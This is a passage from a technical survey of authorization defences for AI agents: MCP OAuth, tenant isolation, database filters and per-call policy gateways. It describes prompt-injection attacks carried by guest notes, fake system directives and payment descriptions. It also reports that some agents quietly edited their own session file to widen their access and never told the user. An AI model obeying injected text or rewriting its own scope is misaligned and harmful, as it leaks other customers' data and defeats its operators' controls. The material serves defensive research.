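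The Model Context Protocol's July 28, 2026 revision, current in late 2026, deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it for authorization servers that don't support metadata documents. The protocol's policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so builders will have to deal with self-registered clients until at least July 2027. Gateways that move to metadata documents still need consent for each client, because a gateway with a fixed identifier at GitHub sends GitHub that same identifier however its own clients registered.

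The July revision also requires clients to store their credentials separately for each issuer and to check the issuer's name when a login reply contains one. This check helps stop a malicious authorization server from obtaining a code that an honest one issued.

The revision also removed protocol-level sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The agent can write any text in that argument, including another user's handle, so the gateway should look up each handle together with the user identity from the token.

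### Measured compliance

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

They then tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each:

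| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Accepted any redirect address from an anonymous client | 114 |
| Allowed a client to omit or weaken PKCE | 81 |
| Did not show the redirect address to the user | 72 |
| Accepted a redirect address that differed from the registered one | 28 |
| Trusted an altered redirect address inside the state | 7 |

The researchers chose the 119 servers because they offered dynamic registration and allowed a test to be completed, so the results don't show how common these flaws are among all OAuth servers. The most common flaw isn't enough for an account takeover, since the attacker also needs either the user to approve the client or an earlier approval to exploit. None of the study's nine flaw types is simply a failure to record consent for each client, so the share of gateways that do record it remains unknown.

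The study dates from May 2026, before the latest revision. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) warned in November that older servers may not have kept up. Adoption of metadata documents was slow at first. Obsidian Security found that only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers supported them.

Hosting platforms may improve compliance faster than individual developers do. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that no server hosted by the platform Smithery was open without authentication, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere, though that 35% is only seven servers. Smithery's gateway requires a token for every server behind it, which plausibly explains the difference, because a developer can't forget to add the check.

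### Valid tokens for the wrong refund

SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* describes gaps that remain when every token passes every OAuth check. If Maya's agent asked for a refund of payment 8814 instead of 8841, the token would still have the right user, actor, audience and scope. The support system can verify who is making the request, but not whether anyone asked the agent to refund that payment.

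Narrower scopes help only a little, because a scope such as `refunds:write` usually covers a kind of operation, not a particular payment. MCP lets a server ask for more scopes during a task, and it advises the client to request the new ones together with those it already had. This avoids repeated logins, but permission that Maya approved for one refund can remain available after the agent has moved on to reading customers' emails. To refuse a refund for payment 8814, the gateway has to check the payment number or accept only a capability for payment 8841.

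## Removing the choice of tenant from tool parameters

A valid token can also give access to too many customers' data. Many services store data for several customers, called tenants, together. Usually, the caller names a tenant in each request, and the service checks that the caller may see that tenant's data before filtering it.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this design fails when the caller is a language model. The paper studies a hotel management service in which each hotel is a tenant. Three of its four authors work for the company that runs the service.

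Suppose Lena's account covers three hotels she manages: Harbour, Station and Park. She asks her agent to summarize this week's bookings at Harbour for its owner. The agent calls get_reservations, a tool that takes a hotel and a maximum number of rows. One of Harbour's bookings has a guest note containing an instruction to include Park's bookings too, so the agent calls the tool again with Park as the hotel. The tool server finds Park on Lena's account and returns the bookings, and Harbour's owner may then receive Park's guest list.

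The check worked correctly. If E(p) is the set of tenants that user p may see, the server accepts tenant t whenever t ∈ E(p). An ordinary program's code determines which t it sends, so an attacker has to change that code or steal a credential. A model's choice of t depends on everything it has read, including guest notes. One successful injection can therefore reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over all t in E(p),

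where Rows(t) is the data of tenant t. For Lena that means three hotels, and for the operator of a large portfolio it means the whole portfolio.

Whether the server is a confused deputy here depends on who counts as the requester. If it is Lena, the first clause of Gallo's condition fails, because she is allowed to read Park's bookings. If it is this agent run, and the run's grant covers only Harbour, the server used its own database access to do something the run was not entitled to cause. To enforce that limit, the server needs a record that the run is for Harbour, and that record can't come from an argument the agent writes.

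### A deputy that chooses unpredictably

Baig and colleagues call a program a stochastic deputy if it has three properties:

- It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which ones to use.
- Its selection is not deterministic. The same input can lead to different choices, and no proof ties the choice to what the requester is entitled to.
- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel, so an attacker's text competes with the user's instructions.

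A developer can't establish that such a program is safe by testing it, because successful trials, however many, only put a likely upper limit on its failure rate. The definition treats the agent as the deputy, but in the tested system the agent had no database credentials, and the tool server did all the database reads.

### Taking the tenant from a credential

The proposed remedy is to remove the hotel from the tool's parameters. The only parameter left is the maximum number of rows, so the model cannot name Park in a tool call. The server verifies a signed token and reads the permitted hotels from it. A proxy in front of the server deletes any identity headers the client sent.

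The service must still parse the token carefully. It lists each tenant as a path ending in a number, and an early version of its parser accepted digits from any script. A path written in Arabic-Indic digits led to the same tenant as one written with the digits 0 to 9, although an administrator would have seen two different groups. The parser now accepts only the digits 0 to 9, with no leading zeros. It also rejects a token that contains a malformed grant, because skipping the grant would silently reduce the user's access and look like an ordinary fault.

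Some existing tools support this approach. Google's *AuthServices* describes a database tool server that can replace a parameter's value with a field from the user's identity token, and Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* shows this with a tenant identifier.

However, removing the parameter doesn't confine the run to Harbour if the token lists all three of Lena's hotels. The formal goal in *The Stochastic Deputy* is that a session never returns rows from outside E(p), and the ordinary tool with a checked parameter already meets it. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that this goal doesn't limit a session to the tenant the user had in mind. When a task concerns one of several hotels, their design uses an earlier tool to return the permitted ones, and the server checks the selection. If the agent makes that selection, a guest note can change it to Park.

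It is better for Lena to select Harbour before the run starts and for the token to cover only Harbour. Descope's vendor guide *Multi-Tenant MCP Server* describes this kind of login, in which the user picks a tenant on the consent page, the token carries that choice, and changing tenant requires a new token. This is less convenient for someone who moves between hotels all day, but the agent can't switch hotels alone.

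### Three interfaces compared

The experiment did use one hotel at a time. Baig and colleagues gave agents hotel tasks under a test account that covered three hotels, with one of them as the working hotel. They compared three interfaces:

- **Parameter.** The agent names a hotel, and the server accepts any of the three.
- **No parameter.** The server reads the working hotel from a session file.
- **Parameter with a warning.** A standing instruction also forbids the agent to retrieve another hotel's data and says to ignore any text that asks for it.

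The 373 trials used eight model configurations and four kinds of request. The first was an ordinary task, as a control. The second used a plausible pretext: the user said they were preparing a comparison and asked for another hotel's figures. The third imitated a privileged system directive, and the fourth hid an instruction in a guest note. A trial counted as a leak if the server logged a tool returning a row from another hotel.

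These are the leaks under the plausible pretext:

| Model | Parameter | No parameter | Parameter with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
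| Total | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

With the parameter, 26 of the 41 agents tried to read the other hotel's data, and the server gave it to all 26. Without the parameter, no call for another hotel passed through the tool. The 12 leaks in that column came from agents that changed the session file.

The overall rate of 26 in 41 depends heavily on which models the researchers ran and how many times they ran each one, so it is a poor estimate of the risk in another system. Two of the models had only three trials each with the parameter, and the two small open models had one each. The result that all 26 attempts succeeded is more reliable, because it follows from the server's rule.

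Whether those 26 reads did any harm is also debatable. The request came in the user's own message, the user's account covered the other hotel, and a real manager might well want that comparison. The trials show that a checked parameter doesn't limit a run to one tenant, but somebody still has to decide whether it should be limited.

### Injected instructions and the written warning

The injection trials are closer to Lena's case. With the parameter and no warning, the models differed sharply:

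| Model | Obeyed the false system directive | Obeyed the guest note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

GPT-5.4 mini obeyed every false directive but no guest note, so resistance to one attack did not predict resistance to the other. Llama's two results may be clean only because a very small model failed to follow the instruction. Baig and colleagues report that their conclusions changed twice as they tested more models. Results from Claude alone suggested that models resist injection well, results from the older GPT and Gemini configurations suggested the opposite, and GPT-5.6 then refused everything. An operator who changes or updates a model may therefore change the leak rate without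 changing any other code.

With the warning, there were no leaks in 33 pretext trials, which is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to 10%. Claude leaked in all 18 trials without the warning and in none of 18 with it. GPT-5.6 leaked nothing either way, so only Claude's results show an effect. Nobody tested the warning on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, which had most often obeyed injected instructions and so need it most. A warning is easy to add and worth including, but these results are weak evidence of how well it would work on those two models.

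### Agents that rewrote their own scope

In the experiment, the session file was plain text, stored where agents with a shell could write. Eleven of 13 Gemini agents and one of 13 GPT-5.4 mini agents used the shell to put the other hotel's number into a session file and then called the tool again. None of them told the user.

Five of the 12 wrote a new session file elsewhere, and seven edited their existing one. The first detector looked for unfamiliar file locations, so it caught only the first five. The researchers found the other seven by checking which hotel was active at each call.

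Some agents also used the session file of a neighbouring trial. The server's log recorded those calls under the trial that owned the file, so one agent that had done nothing wrong appeared to have obeyed an injection. The researchers excluded these calls by comparing timestamps. Any log that identifies callers only by the credential they present can attribute calls to the wrong run.

Only agents with a shell forged files, but not every model given a shell did so. Claude forged nothing in 15 trials with only the tools, or in 15 more with a shell and file access as well. Some Claude agents considered editing the file and decided against it, but an operator shouldn't rely on that.

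In the deployed service, a signature protects the scope, and an agent can't produce a valid signature without the identity provider's private key. The researchers sent the server seven bad requests, and it refused them all. One request included a token whose list of hotels they had widened without signing the token again. They did not test whether the server accepts a valid token.

A signature prevents Lena's agent from altering a token, but if the agent can read another run's token, it can present that token unchanged. The harness should therefore keep tokens outside the sandbox and attach them to calls itself, and the server should check that each token belongs to the run that sent it.

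### Whether a language model defeats Hardy's remedy

Baig and colleagues claim that the classical remedy for confused deputies, passing the deputy an unforgeable designator, fails when the deputy is a language model. They argue that the remedy works only if the deputy can reliably distinguish instructions from data, and that a language model can't.

In Hardy's remedy, the compiler uses the capability the user passed in, so the deputy doesn't need to reason well. Mark Miller says in the mailing-list thread Karp started that the confused deputy attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy".

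The claim treats the agent and the tool server as one program. Giving Lena's agent a capability won't stop it from choosing badly. But the tool server is deterministic code, and it can refuse a request for Park's bookings from any run that has a capability only for Harbour. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway like this that forwards a tool call only with a signed token for that action and resource, whatever the model proposed.

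The checked parameter, by contrast, resembles William Leslie's counterexample from the same thread, because the server has access to every hotel and lets the agent choose one.

*The Stochastic Deputy* supports this reading in its related work section, where it says that the capability remedy "maps precisely onto removing the tenant parameter". That statement is correct when the credential covers one hotel, because the credential then both designates the hotel and authorizes the read. However, it contradicts the paper's earlier claim that the remedy fails.

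The claim does hold for an agent that needs several capabilities at once. If Lena asks for a comparison of Harbour and Park, the agent has to read both, and it could put Park's guest list in the message to Harbour's owner. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent a leak to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and an outsider can observe. Lena could avoid the problem by giving each hotel to a separate agent run and having ordinary code compare the two sets of totals.

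### Enforcing the tenant in the database or in application code

Once the server has the right tenant, it still has to filter every query by that tenant. If each tool adds its own filter, a programmer can forget one. With n tools and m tables, there are up to n × m places to make that mistake, and a query with no filter returns other tenants' rows without any error. Baig and colleagues describe two ways to add the filter in a single place.

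One way to do this is to have the database enforce the tenant filter. The application's account has no permission on the underlying tables and can read only views, which are stored queries that already include the filter. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have a built-in feature for this called row-level security. MySQL doesn't, so the researchers built the views themselves.

The other is to send every query through one module of the application. The module accepts only query objects it built, never raw SQL, and always adds the filter. This requires no change to the database, but the application's account can still read everything.

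| | Database views | Application module |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator has to change | The database's views, functions and accounts | Only the application |
| A programmer submits raw SQL with no filter | The database refuses it | The module raises an error |
| Some code opens its own connection and avoids the module | The database refuses to read the tables | The code can read every tenant's data |

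The database is the better place because a mistake there causes an error instead of a leak. But the company's live service used the application module, because changing the production database needed separate approval. The researchers tried the views only on a local copy.

The views read the tenant list from a MySQL session variable, which the application's account can change at any time, so code that reaches the connection could widen its own scope. SQL Server can make the equivalent value read-only for as long as the connection lasts.

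AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* recommends that the tool server use the tenant's identity to obtain credentials that cover only that tenant's resources. A bug in the server's query code can then expose much less, unless the server also keeps a broader credential for the same data.

Document search needs the same protection, because a search engine ranks documents by relevance, regardless of who may read them. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) built a test service with three invented tenants and 300 documents, then sent 90 prompt injections to each of four configurations. Without an access filter, 62% of the injections retrieved another tenant's documents when the server ran the agent's loop of model and tool calls, and 80% did when the client ran it. With the filter, none did in either case, and searches took about 19 milliseconds longer.

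The users in that test had no right to the other tenants' documents, so the test shows that an ordinary access check works against injection. It doesn't cover a user like Lena, who is entitled to see several tenants' documents. Arceo and Narsing also point out that a client-side filter protects nothing if someone tampers with the client and calls the unfiltered search directly.

Filtering after the search can also leave few or no results, because other tenants' documents can fill the list of top results before the filter removes them. In a test with 100 passages, the top five results included every relevant passage, but with 50,000 passages they included only 0.2% of the relevant ones. A search database that applies the tenant filter during the search avoids this problem.

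### Joins that escape the filter

A filter on one table doesn't protect another table that the same query joins to it. Suppose the server runs this query and filters the reservations by hotel:

```sql
SELECT r.id, c.name, c.phone
FROM reservations r
LEFT JOIN customer c ON c.id = r.customer_id
WHERE r.hotel_id = 12
```

Every reservation belongs to hotel 12, but it may refer to a customer record that another hotel created, because the hotel service keeps a shared registry of guests. Baig and colleagues found that, in the worst case, 15.72% of rows referred to another tenant's record, and every such record they inspected held a name and a telephone number. About two fifths of the relationships they audited crossed between tenants at least once. Another relationship from the same table crossed in only about 0.001% of rows, so a developer can't judge the risk from a few examples.

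Their module now requires programmers to declare each join, and it adds a condition to the join that both records belong to the same tenant. It also logs every joined table. Previously it logged only the main table, so the log would not have shown that a query had read customer records.

### What the filter costs

A token that covers several hotels makes the filter slower, because the database has to test whether each row's tenant belongs to a set. Baig and colleagues timed several ways to do this on a large table with a set of three tenants:

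| How the query tests membership | Median time |
|---|---|
| The function JSON_CONTAINS | 5,781 ms |
| The function FIND_IN_SET | 1,330 ms |
| A join with JSON_TABLE | 101 ms |
| A list the application writes into each query | 81 ms |

JSON_CONTAINS took 57 times as long as JSON_TABLE for the same result. An index lets a database go directly to one tenant's rows, but a query that runs JSON_CONTAINS on each row's tenant number makes the database go through the whole index. JSON_TABLE turns the set of tenant numbers into a small temporary table, and the database looks up each entry in the index. The list in the last row is slightly faster, but the application has to write it into every query, so a view can't use it.

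JSON_TABLE helps only where an index on the tenant exists. About a fifth of the tables had no such index, so the database read the whole table whichever method the query used.

The live service uses the written list with some extra conditions. A query covering 10 tenants took about 1.1 seconds, but one covering 15 took 10 seconds because the database switched to a less suitable index. The views are safer and were also faster, taking 0.9 seconds for 10 tenants and 1.5 seconds for 20.

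Most of this delay comes from how the database is indexed, not from isolation. With three tenants, the module added 387 ms to a simple filtered query, and 346 ms of that was spent excluding rows the service had marked as deleted. An index covering both the tenant and the deletion mark would probably remove most of the delay and the sudden jump, but the researchers could not add one to the read-only copy they were measuring. In another database, the jump might occur at a different number of tenants or not at all.

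A token for one hotel allows a simpler filter but doesn't guarantee a fast query. The live module took 1.4 seconds for one tenant and 0.3 seconds for two, because the database used an unusual query plan for the single tenant. An operator should therefore time the exact queries the module produces.

The service also opens a new database connection for every request. If it reused connections, one could carry the previous user's tenant list into the next user's request, and the error would not appear in the log. Opening and preparing a connection took 638 ms, compared with 30 ms for a typical query. The measurement went through a VPN to a database on a private network, so the delay would be much shorter with the database nearby. The service could avoid most of the delay by keeping a pool of reusable connections and resetting the tenant list each time it took one from the pool. The researchers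 had rejected that option because a failed reset would silently expose another tenant's data, but they now think the long delay is a reason to reconsider.

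## Authorizing each tool call by policy check or by capability token

A builder can remove the tenant from a tool's parameters because one run usually concerns one tenant. Other arguments, such as the refund amount, the payee or the file to change, have to stay because the agent works out their values during the task. The mediator therefore needs an authorization decision for each call that takes those values into account.

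### Showing an agent a tool and authorizing a call

An agent's software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments and their types. Leaving a tool off the list keeps the agent from using it, but the list doesn't determine whether a particular call is acceptable. If Maya's agent can see a refund tool, calls to refund payment 8814 and payment 8841 both have the right name and types, even if only one is acceptable.

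*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls the tool list "capability gating" and a decision about one concrete call "per-call authorization". The tools on such a list aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense, because a tool's name doesn't determine which payment the agent may refund with it.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three agent toolkits at fixed versions and found that none had a default check on argument values between the model's output and the tool's execution.

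| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph, related libraries for building agents | The tool exists and, in common cases, the arguments have the right form | Runs the tool with the model's values |
| LlamaIndex, another such library | The tool exists | Runs the tool with the model's values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit, from the payments company Stripe | The action is on a fixed list, and the Stripe key permits that kind of operation | Forwards the model's amount, customer and payment |

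Developers can add the missing check, for example by requiring human approval, so the finding concerns defaults. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim a vulnerability in any of the products. The audit also leaves out Stripe's remote server, which may have its own checks.

To demonstrate the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock merchant with a LangChain tool called update_payout_account, which sets the account where the merchant is paid. The test supplied a fixed model output that named acct_ATTACKER_999. LangChain ran the tool, and the mock merchant's payouts switched to the attacker's account. LangChain had used the merchant's authority on an account named in the model's output, as Hardy's compiler used its own authority on BILL, a file named by the user.

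Real models do make such calls. In a companion benchmark, injected text presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorized call in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools. It checks each call against a policy and then lets the tool run with its standing authority. The check has five stages:

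1. **Scope.** ScopeGate denies any tool that the policy doesn't list.
2. **Authorization.** If the policy lists the permitted values for an argument, the agent's value must be one of them.
3. **Money ceiling.** An amount must be a finite number between zero and the policy's limit.
4. **Idempotency.** For some calls that change data, trusted code must supply an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate denies the call if the key is missing.
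5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every earlier stage, and it treats an error during checking as a denial.

The payout call fails at the authorization stage because the only permitted account is acct_MERCHANT_001.

An earlier prototype had a bug in its money check. It used a simple comparison, which let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value that programming languages use for undefined results. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false. If a program denies amounts greater than 40, it doesn't deny NaN, because NaN > 40 is false. ScopeGate now accepts an amount a only if

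finite(a) and 0 ≤ a ≤ ceiling,

and NaN fails that test. The same precaution suits other checks in a mediator: the code should define what it accepts, so that a value nobody thought of ends in a denial.

A set of 48 calls designed to get past ScopeGate exposed the bug. They used changed capitals, invisible characters, look-alike letters, wrong types, odd amounts and missing keys. The corrected version allowed none of them. In a separate test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied its 29 unauthorized calls and allowed its 2 harmless ones. The other 9 were malformed. In another test, ScopeGate allowed ten legitimate calls.

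These results are good evidence that the code compares values correctly, but much weaker evidence about a real deployment, where the mistake is more likely to be in the policy. ScopeGate's published algorithm places no limit on an argument if the policy has no list of values for it. It also checks each amount separately, so ten refunds of $40 could all pass under a $40 ceiling. It checks only that an idempotency key is present, so the service behind it has to detect repeated requests.

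### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

Injected text can change the account in the agent's call but not the list of permitted accounts. If the model could add to that list, an attacker could get around it with one more instruction. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed throughout a conversation.

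For Maya's refund, the gateway should take the permitted payment number from a selection Maya makes herself or from a record that no model has written. If it takes the number from her support ticket, and a language model fills in tickets from customers' emails, a customer can indirectly influence the number by writing an email.

Two other systems let a model write the policy under restrictions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before an agent opens any files, a separate model call uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed limit, and each agent working on the task gets only part of what the limit allows.

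The division matters because a policy for the whole task has to allow everything the task needs. If one agent runs the tests and another edits the source code, a shared policy lets both edit. An instruction planted in the test output can then make the testing agent change a source file. In 75 trials on small repair tasks, an injected action took effect 33 times under a shared policy written for the task and 3 times under CapScope. All three attacks that succeeded under CapScope came through an instruction file that coding agents load automatically. Agents completed 68 repairs under each approach. The average run took 316 seconds with CapScope and 194 with the shared policy, partly because some agents kept retrying blocked calls.

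Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. After a tool returns a result, a model may propose a new policy P′, and a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If the test succeeds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. Injected text can still make the policy too narrow, for instance by removing the correct recipient, which would block the user's task without giving the attacker any new permission.

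Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Progent approved every proposed expansion in that test, so the result reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies more than the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

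A list from the operator's own records is the better choice for payouts and refunds, where the permitted values are few and known in advance. Nobody can write such a list for every coding task, so a policy generated from the user's request is a reasonable substitute there, although it relies on the model that writes it. Mellafe Zuvic's stricter rule also covers a model with a hidden backdoor, which could write a harmful policy without reading any hostile text.

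### AGENTCAP's token for each call

AGENTCAP, the gateway that forwards a call only with a signed token, separates the decision from its enforcement. A wrapper around the tools sends each proposed call to a policy engine. If the engine approves, it issues a token, and the gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to an MCP server. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao define the token as

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩.

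| Fields | Meaning |
|---|---|
| j, ρ | The token's identifier and a reference to the log entry for the decision |
| u, s | The agent and the session |
| a, r | The action and the resource |
| i | The purpose the agent declared |
| θ | The agent's trust score when the engine issued the token |
| q, e | The times of issue and expiry |
| b | The number of calls the token permits |
| P, G | The permissions the agent must already hold, and the groups used to forbid dangerous combinations |

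The engine tests seven conditions in order and issues a token only if all of them hold:

1. The agent is not in containment because of earlier behaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Each protected argument has an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds a valid token, from the same session, for every prerequisite.
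7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

In the sample banking policy, an agent must check the balance before it can send money. The token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. The declared purpose adds little protection against injection, because the model supplies it and a misled model can supply any purpose the policy accepts.

An operator should plan for attackers using the trust score to block payments. By default, an agent starts at 0.8, each denial multiplies its score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes one hundredth of the remaining gap to 1. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money. A single denial therefore lowers a new agent to 0.56, and it needs 79 normal outcomes to qualify again. This contains an agent that is probing for weaknesses, but it also lets an attacker stop payments by provoking one denied call.

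An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. If d is the number of further delegations the token permits, and primes mark the new token, the rule is

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

When an agent delegates a token, the recipient gets no more calls or time than the agent had. But the action and the resource must stay the same, so an agent with a token for all bank transfers can't give its helper a token for one particular transfer. Capability systems usually allow this kind of narrowing, called attenuation.

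### A payment whose recipient appears only in untrusted text

The third condition, on the source of each argument, does the most to prevent a misdirected payment. Suppose Maya asks a banking agent to review last week's transactions and then send $12 to account 5521.

1. The agent checks the balance and reads the transactions, with a token for each call.
2. The description of one transaction contains an instruction to send the money to account 9907. The policy labels descriptions as untrusted, and AGENTCAP records that 9907 came from one.
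3. The agent proposes a payment to 9907 and declares the purpose "send_payment", which the policy permits.
4. The policy marks the recipient as a protected argument. The engine finds 9907 only in untrusted text and refuses to issue a token.
5. The engine logs the denial and lowers the agent's trust score.

AGENTCAP would allow a payment to 5521 because that number is in Maya's request, and would do so even if a transaction description also contained it. A user can therefore name a new recipient in the request, whereas ScopeGate would allow the payment only if that account were already on its list.

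The rule can allow wrong calls and refuse legitimate ones. If Maya writes "refund 8841, not 8814", both numbers appear in trusted text, so their origin doesn't show which one she chose. The sample policy protects only the recipient, so an injected instruction could raise the amount to $1,200. Maya may also ask the agent to pay an invoice whose account number appears only on the invoice. The engine would refuse this payment unless the number was also in a trusted source, such as the company's list of suppliers.

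*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the check has to apply to each argument separately. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a manager. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A monitor that checks the call only as a whole must either block the user's email or allow the page to redirect it.

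Their system, PACT, assigns each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. It also follows values from one call to the next. If a value combines two others with origins O₁ and O₂ and trust levels t₁ and t₂, the new value has

origins O₁ ∪ O₂ and trust min(t₁, t₂).

An attacker therefore can't make a value trusted by passing it through another tool. When Fan and colleagues turned off this tracking in a controlled test, PACT blocked 80% of attacks, down from 100%.

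The origin of a value is harder to establish after a language model has handled it. PACT made no errors on 17 scenarios when the researchers supplied the correct origins. On 20 real MCP tools, where it had to infer them, it correctly identified the origin 77.4% of the time and the argument's role 87.1%. Account and payment numbers are good candidates for protection because an agent normally copies them exactly, so a match is easy to find. A file name or search query that the model composed from several sources is much harder to trace.

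PACT's results on AgentDojo are better evidence of usability than of security. On the three strongest models tested, PACT stopped all 27 injection tasks and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary user tasks. That was 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL, an earlier defence that also stopped every injection. But two of the three models resisted 26 of the 27 injection tasks with no defence.

### AGENTCAP's results and its comparison with Progent

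Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AGENTCAP | Successful attacks with AGENTCAP | Fall in completed tasks when no attack was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
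| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 2.0 points |

The AgentDojo losses amount to three and seven of its 97 clean tasks. Each configuration ran only once, so a difference of a few tasks could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the large drops in successful attacks.

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o targeted only the text of the agent's answer, which a tool-call gateway doesn't control. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or delivered the attacker's value through a field that the policy hadn't labelled as untrusted. Because of these policy gaps, the zeros for GPT-5.4 are weaker evidence for the policy than they seem. GPT-5.4 probably didn't attempt the calls that the policy would have let through, and another model might.

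On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AGENTCAP and Progent stopped about the same share of attacks, but AGENTCAP let the agent finish more work:

| | AGENTCAP | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks completed with no attack | 78.35% | 68.04% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 74.88% | 59.64% |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's generated policies often restricted an argument to the values the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. But a model wrote Progent's policies during each run, while the researchers wrote AGENTCAP's policies themselves, using the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks. They froze AGENTCAP's policies before the tests, which prevented any tuning to the results. However, they still knew which tasks the agents would face, which an operator rarely knows in advance.

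The comparison also included two travel attacks that steer the agent toward a different but real hotel. Shi and colleagues had left these attacks out of their own tests and considered them unrealistic.

Nobody has yet tested AGENTCAP against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts. Shi and colleagues tested Progent this way by injecting instructions for the model to widen the policy, and attack success rose only slightly.

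Both kinds of check are fast enough to be practical. AGENTCAP took a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 to verify one. Verifying a chain of three delegations took 151.4 microseconds. PACT completed 99% of its checks in under 272 microseconds, not counting the time spent inferring where values came from.

### Whether AGENTCAP passes capabilities in Hardy's sense

With Hardy's remedy, the compiler needs no policy about which files the user may name. An agent using AGENTCAP, however, starts with a name, such as an account number, and requests permission from the policy engine. Like ScopeGate, the engine must determine whether the agent is entitled to the effect, and the token records its decision.

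The token also doesn't limit the agent to a particular transfer. In the sample policy, the resource is "bank_account/transfers", which covers every transfer, and none of the token's fields contains the recipient or the amount. The gateway's listed checks cover only the action and resource. The protection against account 9907 therefore depends on the trusted wrapper sending the gateway the same arguments that the engine approved. A builder could remove this dependence by including a hash of the approved arguments in the token and having the gateway compare it with a hash of the arguments it receives.

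After the gateway checks the token, the MCP server behind it still reaches the bank with standing access. The bank never receives the token, so it can't refuse a call that skipped the gateway.

Bouras and colleagues describe CapScope as a "reference monitor rather than an object-capability system", because the model still names resources as text and CapScope checks a table to decide whether to allow each request. That description fits a single agent using AGENTCAP equally well. For such an agent, a policy check with the same seven conditions would give the same protection with fewer parts.

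The token is more useful when several agents work together, and here the design does pass authority as a capability system would. A helper can use only the authority its supervisor explicitly delegated, and an agent in another session can't use a copied token. In five controlled scenarios, AGENTCAP blocked all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

### Macaroons and checks by the final service

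A macaroon is a token whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed it for cloud services in *Macaroons* (2014), building on related methods that go back to the Amoeba operating system. The service that performs the operation issues and checks the macaroon, so a mediator in between doesn't need standing access.

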